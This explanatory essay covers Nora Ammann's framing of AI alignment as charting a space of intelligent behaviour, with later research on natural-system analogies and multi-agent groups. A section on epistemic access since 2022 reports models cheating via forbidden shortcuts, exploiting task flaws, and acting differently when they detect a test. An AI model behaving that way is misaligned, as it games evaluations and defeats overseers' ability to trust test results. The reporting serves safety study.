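# Nora Ammann's framing of AI alignment as navigating the space of intelligent behaviour

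## How the 2022 post frames AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably pursue aims that are good for people. Nora Ammann published a short post, "AI alignment as 'navigating the space of intelligent behaviour'", on 23 August 2022, according to the LessWrong index page *PIBBSS*. It appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for people who work on AI risk. Ammann asks how anyone can learn about AI systems that nobody has built yet. She answers by picturing all the forms that intelligent behaviour could take as a space. Research charts that space, and alignment is roughly learning to move through it safely.

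Ammann co-founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) in 2021 and was leading it when she wrote the post. In her Alignment Forum wiki entry, *PIBBSS* (2022), she describes its purpose as bringing knowledge to AI alignment from fields that study intelligent behaviour in natural systems. In the Foresight Institute's profile *Nora Ammann*, she describes her background as complex systems, philosophy of science and political philosophy. In July 2024 she stepped down as director, joined the PIBBSS board and took a post at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), as she explained in *New Executive Team & Board*. She is now Programme Director of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a programme of about £60 million according to her profile at the research programme MATS. It develops mathematical tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified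 software and hardware.

The post is the second of four in Ammann's series *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*. The series covers questions that a philosopher of science might ask about any young discipline: what kind of problem alignment is, which ways of gaining knowledge about it look promising, and on what assumptions. Some of the posts also develop the assumptions behind PIBBSS's own research, and Ammann had already chosen one of the three methods she describes, so her survey is not neutral. She thanks TJ (particlemania on the forums) for discussing and improving many of the ideas in the post. TJ also co-wrote its companion piece of 19 August 2022, which credits TJ with originating many of its ideas.

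### The problem of epistemic access

Ammann's first premise is that alignment researchers largely cannot observe or test the systems they want to understand, because those systems do not exist yet. She calls this the problem of "epistemic access". Medical researchers, by contrast, can study patients and run trials. She concludes that the usual methods of science and engineering are less effective for alignment than for other fields, though still of some use. Experiments on present systems yield data, but someone then has to argue that the data bear on later and more capable systems, and the experiments alone cannot supply that argument.

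Ammann counts building ever taller houses among the problems that ordinary engineering handles well, even though the next record-breaking tower does not exist yet. Its engineers can calculate the loads because a theory that has worked for shorter buildings also covers the taller one. Alignment researchers have no such theory, or none they agree on, so their difficulty does not come only from the absence of the systems they want to understand. Epistemic access therefore comes in degrees, and it is worst when the system does not exist yet and nobody trusts the extrapolation from existing ones. On this reading, which goes a little beyond Ammann's text, her three strategies are rival proposals about what to extrapolate from.

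Ammann uses the space of intelligent behaviour to compare different kinds of system. Each point in the space is one possible form of intelligent behaviour, whatever system produces it, so a chess program, an ant colony and a central bank would all have a place in it. She leaves the size of the space open. Current machine learning, in which programs acquire abilities from data, can reach one region, but nobody knows how much of the space that region covers. She also calls it a design space, which explains the word "navigating", because people move through it by choosing what to build. Charting the space is a separate activity, and the framing doesn't require developers to wait for a chart before they build.

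Ammann offers this framing as a conceptual tool, not a mathematical model. She gives the space no dimensions or measure of distance, so "near" and "far" have no exact meaning in it. This is a limitation because much depends on how far future AI systems will be from the ones people already understand. *The space of systems and the space of maps*, a related essay that draws partly on Ammann's ideas, starts from the premise that researchers know little about where in the space dangerous AI will appear. It argues that one good bet is to look for concepts general enough to apply wherever future AI could be. These concepts should also apply to human beings and human groups, since people want AI to be aligned with them.

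### Three ways of charting the space

Tinkering means experimenting with current machine-learning systems by trial and error. Researchers study how the systems behave, how they fail to be safe, and what it would take to make them safe. In spatial terms, they work along the boundary of the region that present technology can reach. They can examine these systems directly, but their findings may not hold beyond that boundary. Ammann describes theAI safety case for tinkering as a hope that some of the findings will generalise. She counts most of what people call AI safety research as tinkering.

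One of her examples is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a training scheme that the researcher Paul Christiano proposed. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the team's answers faster and on its own. The person then works with copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats, so that ability grows while human judgement remains part of the process. Ammann classes IDA as tinkering only tentatively, because although it relies on ordinary training methods, the argument for its safety depends heavily on an idealised account of where the repeated cycle would lead.

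Idealisation starts from a theory of perfect reasoning, such as decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose). Researchers work out what an agent that fully met the theory's standards would do and what would make it safe. This explores the far limits of the space, where capability is very great. Much of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agency, goals and optimisation are, works this way. Functional Decision Theory is a good example, although Ammann and TJ mention it in the companion piece for a different purpose. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside another party's prediction of the agent.

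Idealisation is attractive because, unlike prosaic alignment, it does not have to assume that advanced AI will be an extension of current machine learning. Ammann sees reasons to think that this makes it more relevant to advanced AI and reasons to think that it makes it less relevant, and she does not decide between them. She does identify its limited empirical grounding as a weakness. An engineer may learn little about a machine that has to take shortcuts from even a correct theorem about a reasoner with unlimited time and memory, and there is no ideal agent on which to test the theorem.

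Intelligence-in-the-wild, the approach that PIBBSS set out to foster, studies natural systems that already behave intelligently, such as brains, evolution, markets and institutions. It covers parts of the space of intelligent behaviour that nature and history have filled. Like tinkering, it is empirical, but it observes different objects. Ammann says it involves a sort of "realism" about intelligence, meaning that intelligence is a phenomenon people can observe every day as well as a theoretical construct. The approach's obvious weakness is its assumption that natural and artificial systems share principles. Her examples include Andrew Critch's use of ideas from sociology and the comparison with human evolution in the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. In 2022 she thought such work was rarer than the other two kinds, which partly explains why she wanted an organisation devoted to it.

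Ammann attaches two caveats to the scheme. First, the strategies overlap (IDA is an example), and a single research agenda may draw on more than one. Second, the scheme is independent of a more familiar division in the field, between work that clarifies confused concepts and work that solves problems. Her strategies differ in the kind of system researchers theorise about, or in where they look for empirical support. An experimenter who studies language models is tinkering whether the aim is to find out what "deception" means in such a system or to stop it.

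She does not rank the three approaches, and the framing gives no way to do so. It does suggest a reason to pursue them together, since they can go wrong in different ways. An experimenter may have excellent data on unrepresentative systems, while a theorist may be considering systems of the right capability with almost no data. A regularity that appears in both trained networks and animal brains, and that theory also predicts, is better evidence about an unbuilt system than any one of these findings alone. The strength of the inference still depends on how independent the sources are. For example, researchers who take their concepts of "goal" and "agent" from decision theory and then look for them in brains have not gathered fully separate evidence.

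### Maps, dangers, destinations and routes

In the companion piece, published four days before the post, Ammann and TJ discuss what they call "epistemic artefacts", the kinds of insight that conceptual research on alignment might yield. They name four and describe each in terms of travel.

Maps are better concepts of the phenomena at the centre of the problem, such as intelligence, agency, values and power-seeking. One example is *Embedded Agency*, in which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant ask what it is to be an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Standard theory tends to treat agents as separate from their environment, which real AI systems are not.

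The dangers on the map are risk scenarios, which describe how advanced AI could do harm on the scale of a civilisation. In part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which the post cites, people hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and gradually lose the ability to steer. In principle, a complete list of such scenarios with a defence against each would guarantee a safe future. Ammann and TJ do not recommend this as a plan, but it shows why describing a scenario counts as progress even without a remedy. They also want people to approach the risks from many disciplines, because a single perspective is likely to have blind spots.

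Destinations are target behaviours, the parts of the space where an AI system would be safe and aligned. Corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, is one candidate. Describing a destination may require studying how people and groups come to value things, but it may not always. For example, one could specify truthfulness without a theory of human values, although Ammann and TJ do not claim that truthfulness would be sufficient for alignment. They say there is little work of this kind.

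A route is a full proposal that covers both what to aim at and how to get there. One example is Iterated Amplification, the IDA scheme, which appears in both posts and helps show how their classifications fit together. Strategies are distinguished by the source of the research's evidence and artefacts by what the research delivers, so a piece of work has a place in both classifications.

Reliable proposals are the ultimate aim, and the other artefacts are their building blocks. Corrections can pass between any of them, however, which Ammann and TJ illustrate in general terms with the concept of agency. The following example is not theirs. Suppose researchers think of an agent as a single system with one fixed goal. The danger is then a system with the wrong goal, the target is a system with the right one, and a proposal is a method for giving it that goal. Now suppose they come to believe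 that a group can also be an agent, as a firm arguably is, with aims that none of its members holds. This adds a new danger, because many AI systems that each behave well could together pursue something harmful. The target then has to describe how the whole group should behave, and a proposal that certifies systems one at a time is no longer enough.

Someone halfway through a proposal may also notice that its notion of an agent does not fit the system in question, and have to return to the concepts. One researcher may do all of this alone, or separate groups may each work on one artefact and pass results to the others. The second arrangement suits PIBBSS's purpose well. Ammann and TJ suggest that specialists who look at alignment through their own discipline will model it differently and may find approaches the field has missed.

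### Epistemic access since 2022

Ammann wrote three months before the release of ChatGPT, and her first premise now needs revising. The rest of this paragraph is an assessment from 2026, not part of her argument. Capable AI agents exist, and outsiders can examine some of them before public release. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 in this way. It judged the model a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but did not rule it out. METR's access was limited. It relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, and Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary. The evaluation also concerned the model's capabilities rather than its dispositions.

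Companies now try to measure dispositions as well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. All of this is tinkering in Ammann's sense, and it is done on systems much closer to the ones she was worried about than any available to her in 2022.

Work with AI systems has revealed a difficulty that the 2022 post does not discuss: a system may respond to a test as a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In these long tasks, an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often voiced a mistaken idea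 of the test's purpose. Telling an agent only that it was under evaluation did not significantly change its results. Telling it the test's true objective or a false one changed results substantially, in opposite directions.

A smaller experiment may well be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's findings, though it seems at first to disagree. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment with a forbidden shortcut and found that it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line to tell the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure was 7%. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). But the line revealed what the benchmark measures as well as its existence, and according to Hsu and Arnesen's findings, what it measures is the information that matters.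 peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single environment, chosen because it had been the most telling in earlier tests. Still, a low rate of cheating in obvious traps is weak evidence of honesty elsewhere, since Fable 5.2 also took few of the planted shortcuts across a wider set of traps but then exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that was not designed as a trap.

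The same problem appears in Anthropic's own figures. Using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, the company's auditors found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little estimate of how far the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. This is a good objection, because experimenters need to know the size of a bias to correct for it. Watching models in real use avoids some of this problem, but the UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

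Part of the original difficulty also remains. Researchers can test a generation of models only after it has been trained, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, even an honest and thorough examination of this year's models could be a poor guide to next year's. Tinkering has become much stronger since 2022, but researchers still need a reason to believe that its findings will carry over, and they can't get that reason from the models already tested.

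## Can principles found in natural systems be carried over to AI?

If some principles governed intelligent behaviour in every kind of system, researchers would have a reason to expect their findings about natural systems to hold for AI that nobody has built yet. Intelligence-in-the-wild, the strategy Ammann chose for PIBBSS, depends on such principles existing. In a follow-up post she examines this assumption and calls the strategy an epistemic bet. Researchers cannot know whether an approach will work before they try it, but they can have better or worse reasons for trying it.

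### The premises of the bet

Her argument can be divided into four claims. The first is realism about intelligence, the view that it is more than a convenient way of talking. "Weed", by contrast, is just a convenient word. Weeds have little in common beyond growing where people don't want them, so nobody could discover the laws of weeds. The second claim is that some of the principles behind intelligent behaviour hold across different materials and scales, so something biologists learn about an ant colony could also be true of a brain or a computer. The third is that people can study these principles in existing systems, and the fourth is that what they learn will help them design AI systems with the properties they want.

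Ammann expects some features of intelligent behaviour to depend on how a system is built, but thinks it is enough if the principles are mostly the same across natural and artificial systems. She also wants the research to establish how much these systems have in common, so a comparison that fails is also a finding, because it shows which features depend on the material or the scale. This is reasonable for a research programme but weaker as a basis for safety, because an engineer who relies on a principle that holds in most systems needs to know whether the AI system in question is an exception.

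To describe partial similarity more exactly, Ammann borrows a distinction from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) separates paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones. The evolution of antibiotic resistance in bacteria, for example, is close to the paradigm, because offspring closely resemble their parents and resistant bacteria leave more offspring. The spread of a fashion is at best a marginal case, because people copy each other loosely and often copy several people at once. A theory can describe the paradigm precisely while allowing for real cases that differ from it by degrees.

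Ammann wants to treat intelligence the same way. Comparing natural systems would show which principles belong to the paradigm and which features of a system's construction make it a more marginal case. This would not settle how marginal AI is. If trained networks turn out to be marginal cases, even well-established principles may only partly apply to them.

### When an analogy is usable

Ammann takes her test for a good analogy from *The Sciences of the Artificial* by Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer. Simon distinguished an artefact's inner system, or how it works inside, from the outer environment in which it has to reach its goal. Very different inner systems can reach the same goal in the same environment. For example, a thermostat can keep a room warm using either a microchip or a strip of metal that bends with heat. Ammann's first condition is that an analogy should be based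 on this functional equivalence. She also requires being able to ignore the details of construction and keep the features that matter for the behaviour in question. Simon thought this especially feasible when the behaviour arises from how the parts are organised and depends on only a few properties of the parts themselves.

His example is the electricity that reached his house from an early nuclear power station at Shippingport. The station was not simulating a coal plant or a windmill. Maxwell's equations, which describe electric and magnetic fields, hold whatever the source, so a person can predict how a lamp will behave without knowing what generates its power. Ammann believes intelligent behaviour is a robust abstraction of this kind.

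The example also shows that whether general principles are enough depends on the question. Maxwell's equations are enough for someone who wants to light a room, but a safety inspector studying how the power station could fail also needs to know whether it runs on coal or uranium. Alignment researchers, like the inspector, often need to know how a particular system could fail. Physicists also have strong experimental support for Maxwell's equations, while nobody has an equivalent theory of intelligence. The comparison with electricity illustrates what success would look like, but on its own gives no reason to expect success.

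Ammann sees several uses for analogies. The most modest is to prompt questions. Her rough comparison of how different systems learn leads her to ask whether science as a whole is a process that pursues goals. Analogies can also help people apply knowledge of a well-understood system to a less understood one. For example, researchers studying cultural evolution can use what biologists know about biological evolution to work out what to look for, provided the two processes are similar enough. Designers can use analogies to borrow solutions from other systems and learn from how those systems fail.

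Ammann illustrates such borrowing with markets and Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Firms pursue profit, which is only a rough measure of the good they do, yet markets provide people with many things they value. Ammann asks why Goodhart's law does not undermine markets entirely, and whether policies against monopolies and rent-seeking (gaining wealth without creating any) might suggest ways to make machine-learning systems more robust. For contrast, she describes a scenario based on an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. One AI-run company mines iron and sells it to another, which uses the iron to build mining machines and sells them back to the first. Both companies make profits without benefiting any human.

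Ordinary firms eventually have to sell to people, who can refuse to buy, but the iron loop has no such buyers. A researcher could ask what provides a similar check when developers train an AI system, and whether that check would still work as the system became more capable. Researchers can investigate this in machine learning even if markets and neural networks have little else in common.

### Evolution and training as a hard case

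The comparison between evolution and AI training is a harder test of whether principles carry over. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues use it to explain how a trained model could acquire goals of its own. Evolution corresponds to gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers step by step to improve its score. Genetic fitness corresponds to the score, and humans to the trained model. Evolution favoured whatever helped people leave descendants, but humans want food, friendship and status, and use contraception. Training might likewise produce a model that scores well while pursuing something its developers never intended.

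Natural selection and gradient descent are functionally similar. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes both as optimisers that blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour is right. The dispute is about whether this description leaves out anything important.

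In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues against carrying lessons from evolution over to AI. Evolution shaped human values only indirectly, through genes that influence how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person then acquires values over a lifetime. Gradient descent acts directly on the AI's neural network, so Pope considers it closer to learning within a lifetime. He also argues that evolution had almost no chance of making people care about genetic fitness. Nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept, so people could not differ in how much they valued it, and selection can act only on differences. Hubinger and colleagues had already noticed part of this problem, pointing out in a passage Pope quotes that early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed.

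Pope still used analogies with nature. In thinking about how learned values relate to the training objective, he gave human learning about 60% of the weight and evolution about 4%. The rest went to other sources, including economics and microbial ecology, and he later moved a good deal of weight to results from machine learning. Human learning is more practical to study because there are billions of people to observe and experimenters can study them now. It is also a less alarming comparison, but it does not remove the worry, because people still end up with values that differ from the reward. For example, most people would refuse to press a button that maximised the activity of their brain's reward circuits if it also killed someone they loved.

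*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes another use of the evolution analogy, the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did, and outpace alignment methods. Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which let people pass on what they had learned. By his estimate, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in twenty years. If culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable gain available, since that would require them to be using nearly all their computing power on short-lived learners that they then delete. He still thinks that progress could become very fast if AI took over AI research. He also argues that ancient and modern humans are more like two separate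 training runs than one trained system in an unfamiliar setting, because each learned in their own surroundings.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied in October 2023 with *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He argues that what happened in human history must count as evidence, because it would be strange not to feel differently about AI if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness. The idea of separate training runs does not reassure him, because developers will also keep training new and more capable systems on new data.

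Pope replied in the comments that an event supports a theory only if the theory makes the event more likely. He thinks the human leap was almost certain with or without a general tendency towards leaps, so it is no evidence for one. This reasoning is sound, but it requires the cultural explanation to be nearly complete. If the leap was certain given a general tendency but had only an even chance without one, the human case would be modest evidence for the tendency, favouring it by two to one.

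Recent critics think the dispute over the evolution analogy matters less than it used to. *The evolution argument sucks* (2026) compares using the analogy to estimating the deaths in a particular war from the average for all wars, which makes sense only until there is direct information about that war. There is now much direct evidence about how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding as a better comparison, since breeders, like AI developers, choose both the surroundings and the traits they reward. Language models can also define genetic fitness on request, so training does not face the obstacle evolution faced, although a model may understand its developers' goals without adopting them. Still, in a comment on *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Charlie Steiner suggests that evolution might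 be a better analogy than human learning if future systems do a lot of learning how to learn.

Whether the analogy passes Simon's test depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Hubinger and colleagues can use it to show that a process that selects for one thing may produce a system that pursues another, since one case proves this is possible, whatever the details of DNA. Even *The evolution argument sucks* accepts this. The analogy can support a forecast of how often or how badly this will happen in AI training only if evolution and AI training are alike in whatever determines the outcome, and Pope identifies several important ways they differ.

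### The charge of shallowness

A wider objection is that nature is so varied that people can find a comparison to fit almost any belief about AI. PIBBSS's organisers recognised the danger of shallow analogies and relied partly on mentors from alignment research to filter them out. In a well-known criticism of such analogies from 2021, Yudkowsky objected to forecasts that use biology to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Some forecasters estimate how much computation a human brain performs, or how much evolution needed to produce one, and work out when computers will offer as much. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems use computation differently, so the amount involved in one does not tell us the amount needed for the other. He points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

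Ammann's test leads to the same conclusion. The number of operations a brain performs is a fact about its inner system, and functional equivalence gives no reason to expect an AI system to share it. But the test can't fully prevent convenient choices, because someone still has to decide which features matter and may pick those that support a view they already hold. Evolution, human childhood and dog breeding each resemble AI training in some respect, but they suggest quite different degrees of optimism about alignment.

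Ammann answers that an analogy can only begin an inquiry. Researchers eventually have to support it with observation or formal theory, and they may learn as much from the places where it fails. The dispute over evolution supports her on the value of failures. Pope asked why evolution is unlike training and arrived at a useful question about AI, which is whether a system has the concept of what its developers want when it forms its goals. Still, if successes and failures both count as progress, it is hard to show that the approach isn't working. A fairer measure would be how often an idea from another field has led to a result about AI that holds without the analogy, and PIBBSS found that transferring ideas to machine learning was the hardest part of its fellows' work.

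### Levin's work and a common measure of intelligence

Ammann's main example of the approach in practice is the work of Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University. Levin and his colleagues define intelligence as the ability to reach a goal despite changing circumstances, with or without a brain. On this definition, the cells that build a body are collectively intelligent, because they move through a space of possible anatomies towards a particular one and can often reach it even after a disturbance. Ammann admires how Levin combines bold theory with experiments and engineering, which she takes as proof that such research can be more than philosophy.

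*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes several experiments of this kind. Tadpoles with eyes on their tails could learn from what they saw, although the nerves from those eyes reached the spinal cord and not the brain. A cross-section of a newt's kidney tubule normally contains eight to ten cells. In newts produced with extra copies of the genome, the cells were larger and fewer of them formed the same structure. When the cells were enormous, a single one bent around itself to form the tube. The anatomical result stayed the same while the mechanism changed, so different mechanisms can be functionally equivalent even within one species.

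Sceptics doubt that words such as "learning" and "memory" mean the same thing when biologists apply them to cells. If they do not, the common principles may be common only in name. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, try to get past this argument with a number. They describe a problem as a set of possible states and allowed moves, where each move has a cost, for example in time or energy. An agent starts in one state and has to reach a goal state. Their measure, K, compares the agent's expected cost with that of a random search under the same constraints:

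K = log10(cost of a random search / cost of the agent's search)

If a random search uses 1,000,000 units and the agent's search uses 100, the ratio is 10,000 and K is 4. An agent that does no better than chance scores 0, and each additional point means the agent's search uses a tenth as many units.

Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the measure to *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that can follow a chemical gradient. It takes about 100 seconds to travel a tenth of a millimetre, roughly ten times its own length, whereas wandering at random would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times as efficient as chance, which gives a K of roughly 2.2 to 2.3. Another common formula for random movement would halve the estimated wandering time, but this would lower K by only 0.3.

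The choice of baseline matters far more in Chis-Ciure and Levin's other case, a flatworm that regrows its head in water containing barium, which destroyed the original head. They assume that the worm has to find the right ten genes out of about 2,700, which gives a K of about 21. If it needed only five genes, the same arithmetic would give a K of about 9. They accept that K is only as good as its random baseline, and they see an advantage in researchers having to state their assumptions to calculate it.

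A common measure makes organisms comparable but doesn't show that they work by the same principles, just as comparing the speeds of a cheetah and a motorcycle doesn't explain how either one moves. K could still help to test a proposed principle. Because the scores for independent stages of a search add up, researchers could check whether the same kind of stage accounts for most of the saving in different organisms. A more serious limitation for alignment is that K measures how efficiently a system reaches a goal that an observer has attributed to it, while alignment researchers also need to know which goals the system actually has.

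### How far AI may be from nature

The current case for learning from biology covers design as well as measurement. Pezzulo and Levin propose five principles. Organisms are autonomous from the start, grow out of active parts, and continually rebuild themselves. They make use of physical limits as well as tolerating them. Their parts also constantly exchange signals, which allows a goal of the whole organism to direct the parts. Pezzulo and Levin think most current AI differs because developers supply the data and goals, and the components have little independence. They acknowledge that this is changing as AI systems do more of their own exploring. They also disclose that Levin's laboratory receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that aims to work on AI inspired by biology.

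Pezzulo and Levin mainly want more capable machines, so their case only partly serves Ammann's purpose. A system that sets and protects its own goals may be more robust, but it is also what many alignment researchers fear. How organisms fail may be more useful to these researchers. Pezzulo and Levin describe cancer as cells ceasing to serve the body's goals and returning to pursuing their own survival and reproduction. They see no equivalent problem in robots for now, because engineers give the parts so little autonomy, but they warn that this could change. A system of many AI agents would be an obvious place to look for the problem.

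Principles that hold in nature may not apply to future AI if it is very different from anything that evolution or society has produced. Pope concedes that human learning covers only a tiny region of the space of possible minds, and *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* describes trained AI systems as "not fully precedented by anything in our history". Pezzulo and Levin speculate, however, that different systems may face some of the same problems, and that these may have so few good solutions that the systems arrive at similar ones from different starting points. Eyes, for example, evolved independently in several lineages, and AI models with different designs seem to develop similar internal representations. Pezzulo and Levin admit that the models may be alike for a trivial reason, such as shared training data.

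If principles found in natural systems can be carried over to AI, the most likely candidates are those that come from the problem being solved. Any system that searches a vast number of possibilities, whether for food or for a mathematical proof, needs some way to avoid trying them all. Principles that come from the limits of living bodies are riskier to transfer. People die and cannot copy what they know directly into another brain, and some institutions depend on those limits. A country may get rid of a bad ruler simply because the ruler grows old, but aging would not protect it from an AI system that can copy itself.

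## Research questions drawn from biology, social science and complex systems

PIBBSS needed questions that a biologist or a lawyer could make progress on in a few months. Ammann and TJ asked the alignment researchers serving as mentors what they wanted from other fields, and sorted the answers into a research map with six clusters. "Understanding and interpreting minds and cognition" covers what goes on inside a thinking system, and "information and goals in autonomous behavior" covers how a system pursues goals on its own. "Safe interfaces to human preferences" is about how a machine could learn what people want without manipulating them. "Processes of knowledge production and reflection" covers how people and institutions such as science form and revise beliefs. "Social and economic coordination" is about how agents with different aims act together, and "evolutionary selection for X" covers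 which traits a selection process tends to produce, where X can be any trait.

The map is a list of interests, and the work it covers ranges from a few paragraphs of questions to a series of experiments on widely used language models.

### Ecology and evolution

Before the first fellowship in 2022, the organisers published four sample proposals for applicants. One, credited to a suggestion by Jan Kulveit, starts from the question of why the tropics have so many species. Some ecologists think the answer involves how much energy flows through an ecosystem. According to the proposal, many organisms in an energy-rich rainforest get their energy in fairly simple ways, while places where energy is scarce have fewer species, several of which are more generally intelligent about finding food.

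If computing power affects AI as energy affects ecosystems, plentiful computing power might favour many specialised AI services over a few general agents. This matters for alignment because a general agent that can plan across many domains poses different risks from a collection of narrow tools. Under the proposal, a fellow would first have examined whether the ecological pattern also holds in deserts, mountains and seas, and whether existing models of energy flow and metabolism could predict how specialised organisms become. The fellow would then have considered what the models imply about AI. The proposal reports no findings.

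The comparison may well lead to the wrong conclusion. A species cannot copy a skill from another species, so an animal that does many things must put food and growth into each ability. Developers can train one general model and run copies of it in thousands of jobs, which spreads the cost of making it general across all of them. Cheap computing power for training could therefore favour general models, while expensive computing power for everyday use could favour small specialised ones.

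Another proposal, from TJ, concerns robustness. Organisms often keep working despite mutations and changes in their surroundings, and biologists have two explanations for this. Natural selection may have favoured robust designs, or robust designs may be so common among possible designs that even a random search would probably find them. TJ asked which explanation would hold for AI training and for corrigibility. If corrigible models are rare, developers will have to select for them deliberately. Robustness alone would not be enough, since a model can also robustly pursue the wrong goal.

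The remaining two sample questions were how new words and concepts spread through a community, and whether reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) explains how people respond to praise and criticism. The second question bears on how far researchers can treat people and AI systems as the same kind of learner.

### Army ants and groups of language models

Matthew Lutz studied army ants for his doctorate at Princeton. The ants link their bodies into bridges that shorten the colony's route and scaffolds that keep ants and prey from falling, without any ant directing the work. In his 2023 fellowship project, "How not to evolve a predatory AI superorganism? Look to the ants", Lutz asked whether groups of language models might likewise develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. Ammann and her co-organiser Dusan mention a range of experiments on this question in their review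 of that year's fellowship, but give no results.

Lutz then took a position shared between the University of York and Advai, a company that tests AI systems. *Ant Inspiration in AI Safety* (Carruthers, 2024) describes one of Lutz's early experiments there. Between 8 and 16 language-model agents talk in pairs and change partners each round. One agent starts with the true answer to a question and the others start with random guesses. If every conversation passed on the answer correctly, the number of agents with the answer could double each round, so all 16 could have it after four rounds. In practice, several false versions soon emerged. This company blog post gives no error rates, so it only illustrates the problem.

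Better evidence that a group can behave differently from its members comes from outside PIBBSS. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied language models playing a naming game. Two agents, drawn at random from a group, each choose one of two words, such as "her" and "his". They gain points if their words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. They get no points for agreement across the whole group, but most groups end up using one word.

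Groups sometimes exaggerated a preference that individual agents already had, sometimes developed one where individuals had none, and sometimes went against the one individuals had. Groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents on "his", although individual agents of all four kinds started with nearly the same tendency.

Group size also mattered. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". To study very large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given every possible memory, and ran simulations from those records. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was as low as two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. A developer who has tested a team of five agents therefore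 can't assume that a team of fifty will behave the same way. But the study only partly answers Lutz's question, because a shared preference for a word is not a new ability, and "misalignment" here means a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values.

Lutz attributes the ants' cooperation to natural selection acting on whole colonies. Workers do not reproduce and are related to each other, so they work for the colony's good. Copies of one AI model are more alike than any two ants, but similarity alone does not make them cooperate. The comparison holds only if something also selects among groups of agents. Lutz thinks developers could create this selection by accident if they optimise the performance of a whole system of agents. If they train each agent separately and combine them afterwards, an army ant colony is a much poorer guide.

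*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) contrasts animal collectives, which rely on large numbers and simple responses to simple signals, with language-model agents, which coordinate in natural language and can each reason about the task. Unlike an ant in a colony, a language-model agent might understand the group's plan and decide to work against it.

### Institutions, norms and law

In a 2021 essay on "multipolar failure", meaning failure in a world with many powerful actors, Andrew Critch uses sociology to ask whether making each AI system safe would be enough. He borrows the concept of a field, a social arena with its own rules and rewards, and draws on the debate over how far social structure or individual choice explains what people do. Critch describes processes that continue whichever agents carry them out. In his main scenario, companies hand management to AI systems because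 competitors that do so pull ahead. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other and eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't. No single company causes this, and if one withdrew, others would take its place.

The scenario is a theoretical argument with no experiment behind it. It depends on AI agents being as replaceable as the firms and employees that sociologists study. If a few developers supplied most of the agents, a single change in training could alter nearly all of them at once, which reformers of human institutions have never been able to do. Any mistake in that change would spread just as widely.

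Ninell Oldenburg's 2023 fellowship project studied how an AI agent could fit into a community without already knowing its rules. In Oldenburg's simulation, an agent assumes that the others share a set of rules and infers those rules by watching the others follow or break them. A hungry agent walking past an apple in someone else's orchard is evidence of a rule against taking it, unless that agent doesn't eat apples. Oldenburg tested whether agents with different initial beliefs about the rules could converge on a stable shared set, including property norms and payment for work that benefits the group. The published version, written with Tan Zhi-Xuan, reports that they can.

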